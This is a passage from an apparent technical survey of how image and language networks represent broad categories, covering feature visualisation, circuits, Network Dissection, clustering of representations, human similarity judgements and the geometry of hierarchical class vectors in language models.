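*Feature Visualization* obtains variety more simply, by optimising several pictures together and penalising similarity between them. One unit's first picture suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, but some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that it detected fur instead. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. From the first picture alone, a researcher would have concluded that the unit represented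 a class, when it tracked a property that many members of the class share. Another unit responded to several types of ball, so it seems closer to representing a class.

Some units remain ambiguous even with varied pictures and photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found a hidden unit for which the 15 most strongly activating images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggest that it may represent "something underwater" or may combine separate detectors that several output classes share. Two other visualisation methods did not settle the question.

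### The dog-head circuit

The weights are another kind of evidence, because they show which earlier units feed into the unit being inspected. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced these connections through InceptionV1. They call a set of linked features, together with the weights between them, a circuit.

The weights between two channels form a small grid, for example 5 by 5, with one number for each relative position. A unit's response can therefore depend on where parts appear. One car unit responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, so the network builds its representation of cars from parts.

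The circuit for dog heads has an extra stage:

1. Over three layers, InceptionV1 maintains two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right.
2. At each step, the two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, so evidence for a left-facing head weakens the response of the right-facing detectors.
3. The weights also encode position. The units for a head with a neck respond to a head only on the correct side.
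4. Finally, other units receive positive weights from both pathways and so respond to a head facing either way. The excitatory weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". A simplified version shows what it achieves. Let l and r, each between 0 and 1, be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. With ReLU(z) equal to z when z is positive and to 0 otherwise, the two pathways and the final unit are

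L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), U = L + R.

A cruder network could simply add up the evidence, l + r, without caring how the parts fit together.

| Image | l | r | Crude sum | Union of two pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumble with half the evidence for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both designs respond equally to the two kinds of head, but only the union rejects the jumble. An optimised picture can also omit one of the cases a unit responds to. If the search starts at l = 0.2 and r = 0.1, it increases U by raising l and lowering r, so it ends at a left-facing head with no trace of the right-facing one. In the crude network, the search raises both l and r and ends with a blend.

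The positive weights from both pathways are fairly direct evidence that InceptionV1 forms this class by grouping. The class is also broader than the network's labels, which name individual breeds. But the dog-head unit groups two views of the same kind of object rather than different breeds. The network classifies the breed only later, in its output layer. An "animal" unit that joined detectors for dogs, cats and horses would use the same operation on less similar inputs, but *Zoom In* doesn't describe one.

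The account of the circuit also has gaps. Some parts of heads influence the later detectors without passing through the left and right pathways. Olah and colleagues planned to test their explanation by editing the weights, but the essay doesn't report such a test.

### A class or a coincidence

Positive weights from several detectors do not always mean that the network has formed a class. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues report that images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property in common. They call such a unit polysemantic.

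The car unit suggests how polysemantic units arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Later layers can still separate dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear together. Like the dog-head unit, these units receive positive weights from detectors for different things, so the incoming weights alone don't show whether those things belong to one class or just happen to share a unit.

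Testing a unit on new kinds of input would help to show whether it represents one broad category or is polysemantic. If a unit responds to footballs and tennis balls because it represents balls in general, it should also respond to a beach ball, even if no beach balls were used to identify it. If a unit responds to cats and cars because it represents a class broad enough to contain both, it should also respond to horses and chairs, whereas a polysemantic unit should mostly not respond to them.

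We can also check how later layers respond. We select images of left-facing and right-facing dogs that excite the dog-head unit equally, then measure a later unit that it feeds. If the network treats the two views as one class, the later unit should respond about equally to both. A later cat unit fed by the cat-and-car unit should respond to cats but not to cars, because input from other units would cancel the effect of the cars.

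Both checks are necessary because labels can also define a class as an arbitrary list, like "airplane or dog" in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The table gives the predicted results.

| Unit | Responds to new kinds of member | Later units treat the cases alike |
|---|---|---|
| Class with something in common, such as balls | Yes | Yes |
| Imposed list, such as "airplane or dog" | No | Yes |
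| Unrelated features, such as cats and cars | No | No |

### Testing the pictures on people

If an optimised picture isolates what excites a unit, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's responses. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two images would excite a unit more. People were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised pictures as a guide (chance was 50 per cent). They were more accurate, faster and more confident when the guides were photographs that strongly excited the unit.

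Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. In one copy, they placed the patch where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Each of five groups of 50 online workers saw a different set of reference images, or none.

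| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with optimised pictures | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The optimised pictures therefore raised people's scores by about seven points compared with having no references, and ordinary photographs raised them just as much. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores.

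The test is limited because its patches had a fixed size and shape and couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. In addition, the test measures predictions about patches, whereas a researcher looking for a class wants to know which kinds of object a unit groups together. Even so, the results don't support the claim that optimised pictures provide better causal information than photographs.

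### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a picture can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised picture shows a donut. It combines an existing feather unit F, an existing donut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised picture. With k a large constant, the circuit amounts to

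B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large constant shuts off B, and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is shut off and A equals D. Rearranging the pictures of all the units in InceptionV1's last layer in this way reduced its accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The researchers used a second method to give all 512 units of a layer in another network nearly identical pictures, without changing that network's accuracy.

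The deceptive unit is also a union over cases, but one of its cases never occurs in photographs. Tracing its incoming weights would reveal the donut unit, which is a good reason to examine the weights as well as the pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether, in an unaltered InceptionV1, a picture optimised for a class such as cat activates the same earlier units as photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised pictures scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third. Such a picture is therefore poor evidence about how the earlier layers process photographs of cats. The test covered only output units, though, so it does not show that pictures optimised for hidden units, such as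 the dog-head unit, fail in the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee accurate predictions of a unit's other activations from the images that excite it most and least and its activations for those images. For any method, there is a possible unit for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the range between the lowest and highest activations. Always guessing the midpoint would never be wrong by more than half the range. The result holds even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network. It concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that most pictures are misleading.

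They recommend using optimised pictures for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside other evidence. Olah and colleagues had already argued for something similar. To show that certain units detect curves, they used optimised pictures, photographs, artificial curves and rotated images. They also examined the weights into the units and the later units that rely on them, and they rebuilt the detector by setting its weights by hand. The objections mostly concern the optimised pictures, but they also apply to the dog-head circuit, because its weights are informative only if the earlier units detect what the researchers think they detect.

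### Network Dissection and broad classes

Inspecting units by hand is slow, and it leaves the choice of label to the researcher. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it with real images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, scenes and colours. For each unit, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images. It then compares the region M above the threshold with the region C that belongs to a concept:

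IoU = (area in both M and C) / (area in either M or C).

A score of 1 would mean the regions coincide. A unit counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04 for some concept, and its label is the concept with the highest score.

These rules put broad classes at a disadvantage. Suppose that animals cover 5 per cent of all positions and dogs cover 1 per cent, and that a unit responds to all animals equally. Its strongest 0.5 per cent of responses all fall on animals, so its score for "animal" is 0.5/5, or 0.10, whereas an ideal dog unit could score 0.5 for "dog". A fifth of the animal unit's strongest responses fall on dogs, which gives it a score for "dog" of 0.1/1.4, or about 0.07. If the data contained no label for "animal", the unit would count as a dog detector. A class that covered 12.5 per cent of positions or more could not have a detector, because even a perfect unit would not score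 above 0.04.

The choice of labels adds to the problem. Bau and colleagues left out 29 names they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car, and they point out that a unit that detects a concept missing from the data will score poorly. A narrow label is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds only to a narrow class, and finding no units labelled with a broad class is weak evidence that the network has none.

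Network Dissection gives good evidence that single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the representation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation kept all the information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, by contrast, the rotation of the hidden representation was arbitrary, and a class usually had no unit of its own. A likely reason is that AlexNet's nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

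### Labels made of several concepts

A broad class without a label might still show up as a combination of narrower labelled ones. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Their search starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step.

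One unit had the label "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The best formula of up to ten concepts scored 0.17. It included bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other places, but excluded football fields. The unit seems to represent something like sports fields, a broader class that has no label in the data, although its boundary differs from that of the everyday category.

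The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Longer formulas can fit better simply because they have more terms, so the increase alone does not show that units represent unions. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination and that the rest responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

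| Type of meaningful unit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts are related in meaning | 50 | Towers |
| The concepts look alike but are not obviously related in meaning | 28 | "Cradle or bus or fire escape", which all have vertical rails |
| One concept with an exception | 10 | "Water or river, but not blue" |

The unit for vertical rails shows that judging units by their labels can be misleading. Its formula looks like a list of unrelated concepts, but its members share a visible property that the dataset had no label for.

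Later work addresses two weaknesses of the method. The threshold keeps only a unit's strongest responses, so a unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to other animals would look like a dog unit. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas within a chosen range of activation, which could expose the moderate responses. The step-by-step search can also discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the overlap score into simpler quantities to find the formula that is certain to score highest. Both methods still depend on concepts that people have named and marked in the images.

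### Units scored against WordNet

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) made the most direct search for units that represent superordinate classes. They took networks trained on ImageNet's narrow labels and used WordNet to group the images into broader classes, such as canine, carnivore, mammal and animal. For each class, they used gradients to select the most relevant parts of a layer's activation map, then trained a linear classifier to separate those parts from the parts for other classes and the background. A unit's score for a class is how much the classifier's output changes when that unit keeps its real activations instead of random ones, averaged over many random selections of the other units.

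In a late layer of VGG19, unit 445 had the highest score for animal, vertebrate, mammal and carnivore, and it also contributed to canine. The broader classes were easier to decode in deeper layers. The F1 score of the "mammal" classifier rose from 0.04 in an early layer to about 0.8 in the late one, where 1 is perfect.

Unit 445 may be an "animal" unit, but a dog unit could produce much the same pattern. Every canine is also a carnivore, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, and dogs are very common in ImageNet, so a unit that responded only to dogs would help with all five classes. Unit 445's responses to birds, fish and insects would be more informative. Wang and colleagues report that it contributes to "bird", which supports the "animal" interpretation. But their score doesn't include the direction of the change, so a unit that provides evidence against a class can score as highly as one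 that provides evidence for it.

The method also revealed an apparently coincidental link between "bird" and "car". Unit 199 contributed to both, and the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

Networks also seem to differ in how many units they use to represent a broad class. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers for "animal" on only the highest-scoring units of a layer and used them to locate birds in photographs. In VGG16, the top 10 per cent of units located 66.6 per cent of the birds correctly, and the top 80 per cent did no better, at 64.8 per cent. In ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 80.2 per cent as the classifiers used more units. A few units may therefore hold most of VGG16's information about animals, while in ResNet-50 the information is spread more widely, and inspecting one unit at a time would miss much of it.

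## Confusions, clusters and similarity structure in image networks

If a network like ResNet-50 spreads its information about animals over most of a layer's units, researchers have to measure those units together. They can also start from the network's mistakes, using a confusion matrix with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the images of the row's class that the network assigned to the column's class. A network that often mistakes beagles for foxhounds but never for teapots probably represents beagles more like foxhounds than like teapots.

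Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined confusion matrices for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels. When they ordered the classes by similarity, two blocks contained more than 98 per cent of the errors. One block held natural things, such as plants and animals, and the other artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. If the blocks were equal in size and errors fell at random, about half would stay inside a block. Within each block, smaller blocks contained most of the confusions.

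The WordNet order gave the same grouping even though it was not derived from the errors. This matters because ordering a matrix by its own contents tends to create blocks. The networks were AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which are now mainly of historical interest, and the exact figures may not hold for newer networks.

### Broad groups in early layers

The two blocks were already visible after AlexNet's first pass through the training images. Smaller groups appeared in the second pass, and by the end most confusions were between closely related classes. The linear theory predicts this order for inputs that share properties.

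Alsallakh and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer and scored it by group, so that mistaking one dog breed for another counted as correct. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output layer, while narrow groups required deeper layers. The small gap between early layers and the output layer can't be explained by broad groups being easier to guess, because both were scored on the same groups.

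This seems to conflict with the result of Wang, Lee and Qi, whose "mammal" classifier did very badly in an early layer of VGG19. But their classifier used only selected parts of the activation map, while the probes here could use the whole image, including the background. Some of the probes' success in early layers may come from sky, water or grass. Alsallakh and colleagues found that background features helped to distinguish some groups, such as fishes, and that shape and pose distinguished others.

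Single units matched the groups less well. No unit in an early layer of GoogLeNet responded specifically to wheeled vehicles. Some in a later layer did, but some vehicle units also responded strongly to mammals because they detected a pose that both groups share. No unit responded clearly more to members of the "devices" group than to non-members, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to the variety of the members. Similarly, the students could list no attribute common to all furniture.

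### Building the hierarchy into training

Alsallakh and colleagues then added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained each branch to predict groups of classes. The first layer had to distinguish only three broad groups, and later layers had to distinguish more. After training, they removed the branches, so the final network was no larger than the original.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
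|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| AlexNet trained with the hierarchy | 34.33% | 13.02% |

They credit the whole improvement to the hierarchy, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The branches also send error signals directly into the early layers, which could help regardless of which groups the branches predict. A network with branches for arbitrary groups would have been the right comparison. Wang and Cottrell's experiment with basic-level labels, which had more controls, produced a much smaller gain.

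### Superclasses built from a network's representations

Ordering classes by WordNet assumes that the human hierarchy is the right one to look for. Lapamnuaypol and Jin'no (2026), in *Investigating hierarchical grouping in CNNs with data-driven superclass construction*, instead derived superclasses from the network by applying agglomerative clustering to the cosine similarities between representations. This method starts with every class in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. Stopping earlier gives a set of superclasses.

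Networks trained on broad and narrow labels for the same images had similar representations in the first half of their layers, according to a standard measure of similarity between layers. On CIFAR-10, t-SNE plots showed images grouped by superclass first and by narrow class in deeper layers. On CIFAR-100, only some of the official superclasses followed this pattern. The data-driven superclasses formed more coherent clusters, especially in VGG16, but some of this gain comes from the method itself, which groups classes that the network already represents as similar. The hierarchy was clearer in networks that pass information strictly from layer to layer than in residual networks, which add shortcuts.

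When a network's grouping differs from the official one, the network may have found a reasonable alternative category or a pattern in how people take photos. *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning* (2022) describes several such differences in a map of CIFAR-100 that a network learned without labels. The official superclasses put "forest" with plain, sea, mountain and cloud, under "large natural outdoor scenes". The network put it beside maple, oak, pine and willow, which is at least as sensible. It also put "flatfish" in the same cluster as boy, man, girl, woman and baby, probably because people often photograph a flatfish while somebody is holding it.

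### Clustering returns a tree even when the data have none

Agglomerative clustering can't report that there is no hierarchy. Whatever distances it receives, it keeps merging until it has a complete tree.

Suppose a layer represents only two properties of an object, its colour and whether it is an animal or a vehicle, along two independent directions. A difference in colour moves an object by 1, and a difference in kind moves it by 1.1. Four objects then form a rectangle, with these distances:

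| | Green frog | Brown horse | Green car | Brown truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green frog | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Brown horse | 1.00 | 0 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Green car | 1.10 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Brown truck | 1.49 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Neither property is nested inside the other, yet clustering merges the frog with the horse and the car with the truck, both at a distance of 1. If we define the distance between two clusters as the average over all pairs with one member from each (average linkage), the two clusters then join at 1.29. The result looks like a taxonomy with animals on one side and vehicles on the other. If we shorten the difference in kind from 1.1 to 0.9, the same procedure groups the frog with the car, and the tree separates green things from brown things.

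The cophenetic correlation measures how well such a tree fits the original distances. It is the correlation, across all pairs of items, between the distance separating a pair and the height at which the tree first joins them. Here the heights are 1 for the two pairs within a kind and 1.29 for the other four pairs, and the correlation is 0.66. With average linkage, the square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the distances that the tree accounts for, here 43 per cent.

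A correlation of 0.66 may sound respectable, but clustering chooses the tree to suit the distances, so even random distances give a positive value. When we assign the same six distances to the six pairs at random and cluster again, the average correlation is also 0.66. The animal-vehicle tree therefore fits no better than chance. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, represented by their properties, the correlation is 1, compared with an average of 0.83 after shuffling. (Four items are too few for a serious test, since one shuffle in five also reaches 1.)

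Another test compares the distances among three items at a time. In a perfect tree of this kind, the two largest of the three distances are always equal. For example, the canary and the salmon are equally far from the oak. The distances among the frog, the horse and the car are 1.00, 1.10 and 1.49, so they fail the test because the two largest differ. The cophenetic correlation can be high just because the data contain two well-separated clusters, with no further structure inside them. Checking triples within each cluster would reveal this.

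### Following the tree in image-text models

Another way to test a tree is to classify images with it. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, did this with 13 models that represent images and text in one space, such as CLIP. They averaged each class's representations, clustered the averages into a binary tree, and assigned each branching point the average of the representations below it. To classify an image, they started at the root and moved at each step to the branch closer to the image. They compared the results with those from choosing the closest class directly.

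| Images | Classes | Correct, choosing directly | Correct, following the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 49% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68% | 18% |

The tree summarises the representations well for ten classes but poorly for 1,000. The drop in accuracy makes the tree look somewhat worse than it is, because a single wrong turn makes the search miss the class. If a path has ten branching points and each choice is right 84 per cent of the time, the final answer is right only about 17 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, the search followed 39 per cent of the correct path on average.

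Schwalbe and colleagues also compared the trees with three large hand-built hierarchies of concepts. Trees built from class descriptions, using the models' text encoders, agreed with these hierarchies slightly better than trees built from photographs. The difference was consistent but averaged only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs were 22 percentage points better for telling classes apart. However, one model's tree built from photographs had a branch that joined bird with deer, which the automatic naming procedure labelled "avifaunal". A model can therefore distinguish birds from deer very well and still group them in a way that doesn't match biological classification.

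### Human judgements at three levels

People's similarity judgements provide another standard, and they don't have to form a tree. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, asked 473 people to pick the odd one out of three photographs. The photographs came from three different categories in coarse triplets, two in boundary triplets and one in fine triplets. The researchers counted a model's choice as the photograph left out of the pair with the most similar representations. Random guesses would match people's choices a third of the time.

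| Triplets | Unmodified models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | 89% |

The models did best at recognising that two photographs showed the same category and a third did not. They agreed with people much less on coarse distinctions. The lowest coarse score, 36 per cent, came from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, and the highest came from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. This fits the earlier evidence that models trained on narrow labels represent broad distinctions weakly.

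A classifier could be close to guessing on coarse triplets even though older classifiers almost never confused natural things with artefacts, because the two measurements concern different distances. An image's errors usually involve only the few classes nearest to it. The classes nearest to a beagle may all be hounds even if the network places beagles no closer to fish than to teapots. The confusion matrix would then show a clean animal block, but the coarse judgements would be wrong. The block structure is therefore good evidence about near neighbours and much weaker evidence that "animal" organises the whole space.

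The coarse scores also depend on the similarity measure. For these comparisons, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe using the dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors as well as with how closely their directions match. An image with a long vector can therefore seem similar to many others, so some of a model's coarse errors might disappear under a different measure.

A broad distinction may also be present in a network's representations but carry little weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human choices about 1,854 objects to learn a linear transformation of the representations in SigLIP, an image-text model. This raised the model's agreement with people on such choices from 44 to 62 per cent. The transformation has more than a million adjustable weights, so success with the same objects would not prove much, but the result carried over to other photographs. The researchers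 used the transformed model to judge ten million triplets from ImageNet and trained other models to reproduce those judgements. On the coarse triplets, these models matched people's majority choices 66 to 69 per cent of the time.

The fine-tuning brought photographs of the same basic-level category closer together, brought those of the same superordinate category somewhat closer, and moved different superordinate categories apart. The models could thus learn a human-like arrangement quite easily, but they had not learned it in their original training.

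### Prototypes and stored examples in a network's space

Reweighting a network's dimensions also helps to predict which category people will choose. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 human judgements on 10,000 photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, about 50 per photograph. People agreed on most of the photographs. They most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and cars with trucks, so their errors too mostly stayed within animals or within vehicles.

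The researchers used these judgements to revisit the dispute between prototype and exemplar theories. They represented each photograph by its activations in a network and calculated its similarity to each class. The prototype models compared the photograph with the class average, while the exemplar models compared it with all 1,000 images of the class. As in Medin and Schaffer's account, the predicted probability of choosing a class was that class's share of the total similarity, but the researchers first raised each similarity to a power fitted to people's choices.

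An early version of the study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), concluded that prototype models outperformed exemplar models, but the published version claims only that they performed comparably. Even this was surprising, because exemplar models had usually done better in laboratory experiments with simple artificial stimuli. The best prototype model was slightly better at predicting people's second most common choice, but a prototype model that couldn't reweight the dimensions did worse than the network's own output probabilities.

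The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Activations from two networks trained with labels predicted people's choices well, while raw pixels, hand-designed features and a network trained without labels predicted them poorly.

Two features of the test favour prototypes. Training had shaped the labelled networks' last layers so that simple boundaries separate the classes, and simple boundaries are what a prototype model produces. The spaces also had many dimensions, and in the researchers' simulations the advantage of exemplars in a few dimensions disappeared in many. (The second explanation covers more of the results, since prototypes and exemplars also performed comparably on raw pixels.)

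The study models people's choices and uses the network only to supply the coordinates. The network's own output layer applies learned weights to its activations, without comparing an image with a stored average or stored examples. The results don't imply that a network keeps a prototype of "dog", let alone one of "animal", which was not among the options.

### Shared category or shared appearance

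The main weakness of all these measurements is that they show which images a network treats as similar, but not why. Members of a category usually look alike and appear in similar places, so a cluster of animals in a dissimilarity matrix may be a cluster of furry brown things on grass. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) point out that images similar in appearance or meaning tend to lie close together regardless of their labels.

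The errors show that networks can group images by appearance rather than by category. In the vision transformer that did badly on coarse triplets, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits, which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. When Alsallakh and colleagues removed the colour from photographs, GoogLeNet's precision fell by 60 percentage points for fruits and 67 for prepared dishes, and it confused food with tableware, containers and fishes, among other things. Part of the drop could have occurred because grey photographs were unfamiliar to the network, but precision fell more for food than for other groups, so the network had probably relied heavily on colour to recognise food.

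Human similarity judgements do not remove the problem, because people also notice colour and shape. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, the last layers of AlexNet and VGG16 explained people's judgements better than most models built from descriptions of visual features, but not better than models built from descriptions of categories. A network can therefore match people's judgements fairly well overall and still miss part of what category membership contributes to those judgements.

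One way to separate the two influences is to predict a network's representations from information that contains only one of them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does this for dimensions that many vision models share. Human raters labelled each dimension as semantic, visual or both. The researchers then tried to predict the scores of 1,854 kinds of object on each dimension from either the objects' positions in WordNet or simple image statistics.

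WordNet's predictions fitted the semantic dimensions better than they fitted the other dimensions. Using this fit to tell semantic dimensions from the others gave a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Image statistics were no better than chance at this, but they identified the visual dimensions with a score of 0.73. An untrained network, which has learned nothing about categories, identified the visual dimensions with a score of 0.75.

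This is good evidence that simple visual similarity does not explain all of the clustering. The semantic dimensions could still track either categories or more complex visual properties, such as having a face, that simple statistics don't capture and that happen to follow WordNet. Look-alike stimuli, such as an object shaped like an animal, can separate these two possibilities more directly.

Printed words offer another way around the problem, because the word "horse" looks nothing like a horse. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of words to DINOv3, a family of models trained on images without labels or captions. After they controlled for similar spelling, they found that the two largest models placed nouns from the same semantic domain close together, and did the same for brand names from the same industry.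 The words' representations also aligned with those of the objects they name.

Fur, colour and shape can't explain this grouping. The models may have learned it from photographs in which words appear on signs and packages near the things they describe, much as word2vec learns from neighbouring words. That would still be an association between things that occur together, but it wouldn't depend on members of a category looking alike.

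## The geometry of word hierarchies in language models' output vectors

A language model receives "canary" and "salmon" as arbitrary symbols, so similar looks cannot explain a hierarchy among words. The unembedding vectors are a convenient place to look for one because they don't depend on the input text. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the leading directions of variation among these vectors separate broad classes before narrow ones. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) claim more specifically, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, that the vector for a broad class is at a right angle to the difference between that vector and the vector for one of its subclasses.

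Critics soon found much the same right angles among emotions, nonsense classes and untrained vectors. The dispute separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a geometric pattern is a by-product of the method, whether it depends on what the words mean, and whether it requires the model to have a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

### Choosing how to measure angles

The angle between two unembedding vectors means little by itself. In symbols, the model's score for token y after the text x is λ(x)ᵀγ(y), where λ(x) is the last hidden state and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by A⁻ᵀ (the transpose of A's inverse), the scores don't change, because

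(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀγ.

The angles between the γ vectors, however, can change completely. The model's behaviour therefore leaves the choice of A open.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, proposes a rule for choosing how to measure angles between vectors. The directions for concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. For example, a writer can switch from English to French without changing whether a word refers to a man or a woman, so the direction for language should be at a right angle to the direction for sex. The researchers call this way of measuring angles the causal inner product. It also lets them treat hidden states and unembedding vectors as points in one space.

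In practice, Park and colleagues estimate A by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where the mean E[γ] and the covariance Cov(γ) are those of the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the mean puts the centre of the vocabulary at zero. The matrix then stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

Suppose the vocabulary's output vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. Two words at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. Whitening moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), where their cosine is 0. Whitening may have removed a distortion or a real similarity, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

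### A class vector with a length

Park and colleagues define a class by a list of tokens. The list for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". Class A is subordinate to class B if every token on A's list is also on B's. A vector ℓ represents "animal" if adding it to the hidden state makes animal words more likely without changing anything else, including the relative odds of different kinds of animal.

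The last condition is strict. The log odds of "cat" against "dog" are the product of the hidden state with g(cat) − g(dog). Adding ℓ_animal to the hidden state changes these log odds by ℓ_animal · (g(cat) − g(dog)), which the condition requires to be zero. So "cat" and "dog" have the same product with ℓ_animal, as does every other animal word. The same argument applies to any two words that are not animals, such as "car" and "flower". The product with ℓ_animal therefore takes only two values across the vocabulary, a higher one for animals and a lower one for all other words. Shifting the origin of the space makes the lower value zero.

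This means that the exact theory doesn't allow for degrees of typicality, so "penguin" is as much a bird as "robin". Saxe and colleagues, by contrast, defined an item's typicality as its position along this kind of direction. Park and colleagues expect training to find only approximate class vectors, with words scattered around the two values and a spread that is small compared with the gap between them.

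A direction has no natural length, so Park and colleagues use the gap to supply one. They scale the class vector so that its product with each member equals its own squared length:

ℓ_w · g(y) = ‖ℓ_w‖² if y belongs to class w, and 0 if it doesn't.

Dividing the product by ‖ℓ_w‖² gives a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. Subtracting class vectors is meaningful once they have lengths, and the contrast between mammals and birds is ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.

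### Why the difference is orthogonal to the parent

The central theorem concerns a class and one of its subclasses, such as animal and mammal:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a difference vector at a right angle to it, so "mammal" and "animal" are not themselves orthogonal. If the animal vector has length 3 and the difference has length 4, the mammal vector is the hypotenuse of a right triangle, with length 5, and its cosine with the animal vector is 3/5.

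The proof has three steps:

1. Take the product of the refinement ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal with each word. All mammals have one value, all other animals have a lower one, and everything else has zero.
2. Adding the refinement to a hidden state therefore shifts the odds between mammals and other animals, without changing the odds within either group. In other words, it represents the contrast between the two groups.
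3. That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding ℓ_animal must not affect it. Under the causal inner product, a vector that leaves a contrast unaffected is at a right angle to the vector representing the contrast.

It also follows that the refinements for birds and mammals are both orthogonal to ℓ_animal, as is the contrast between them, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. That contrast is also orthogonal to the contrast between plants and animals. Successive refinements, from organism to animal and from animal to mammal, are orthogonal to each other as well.

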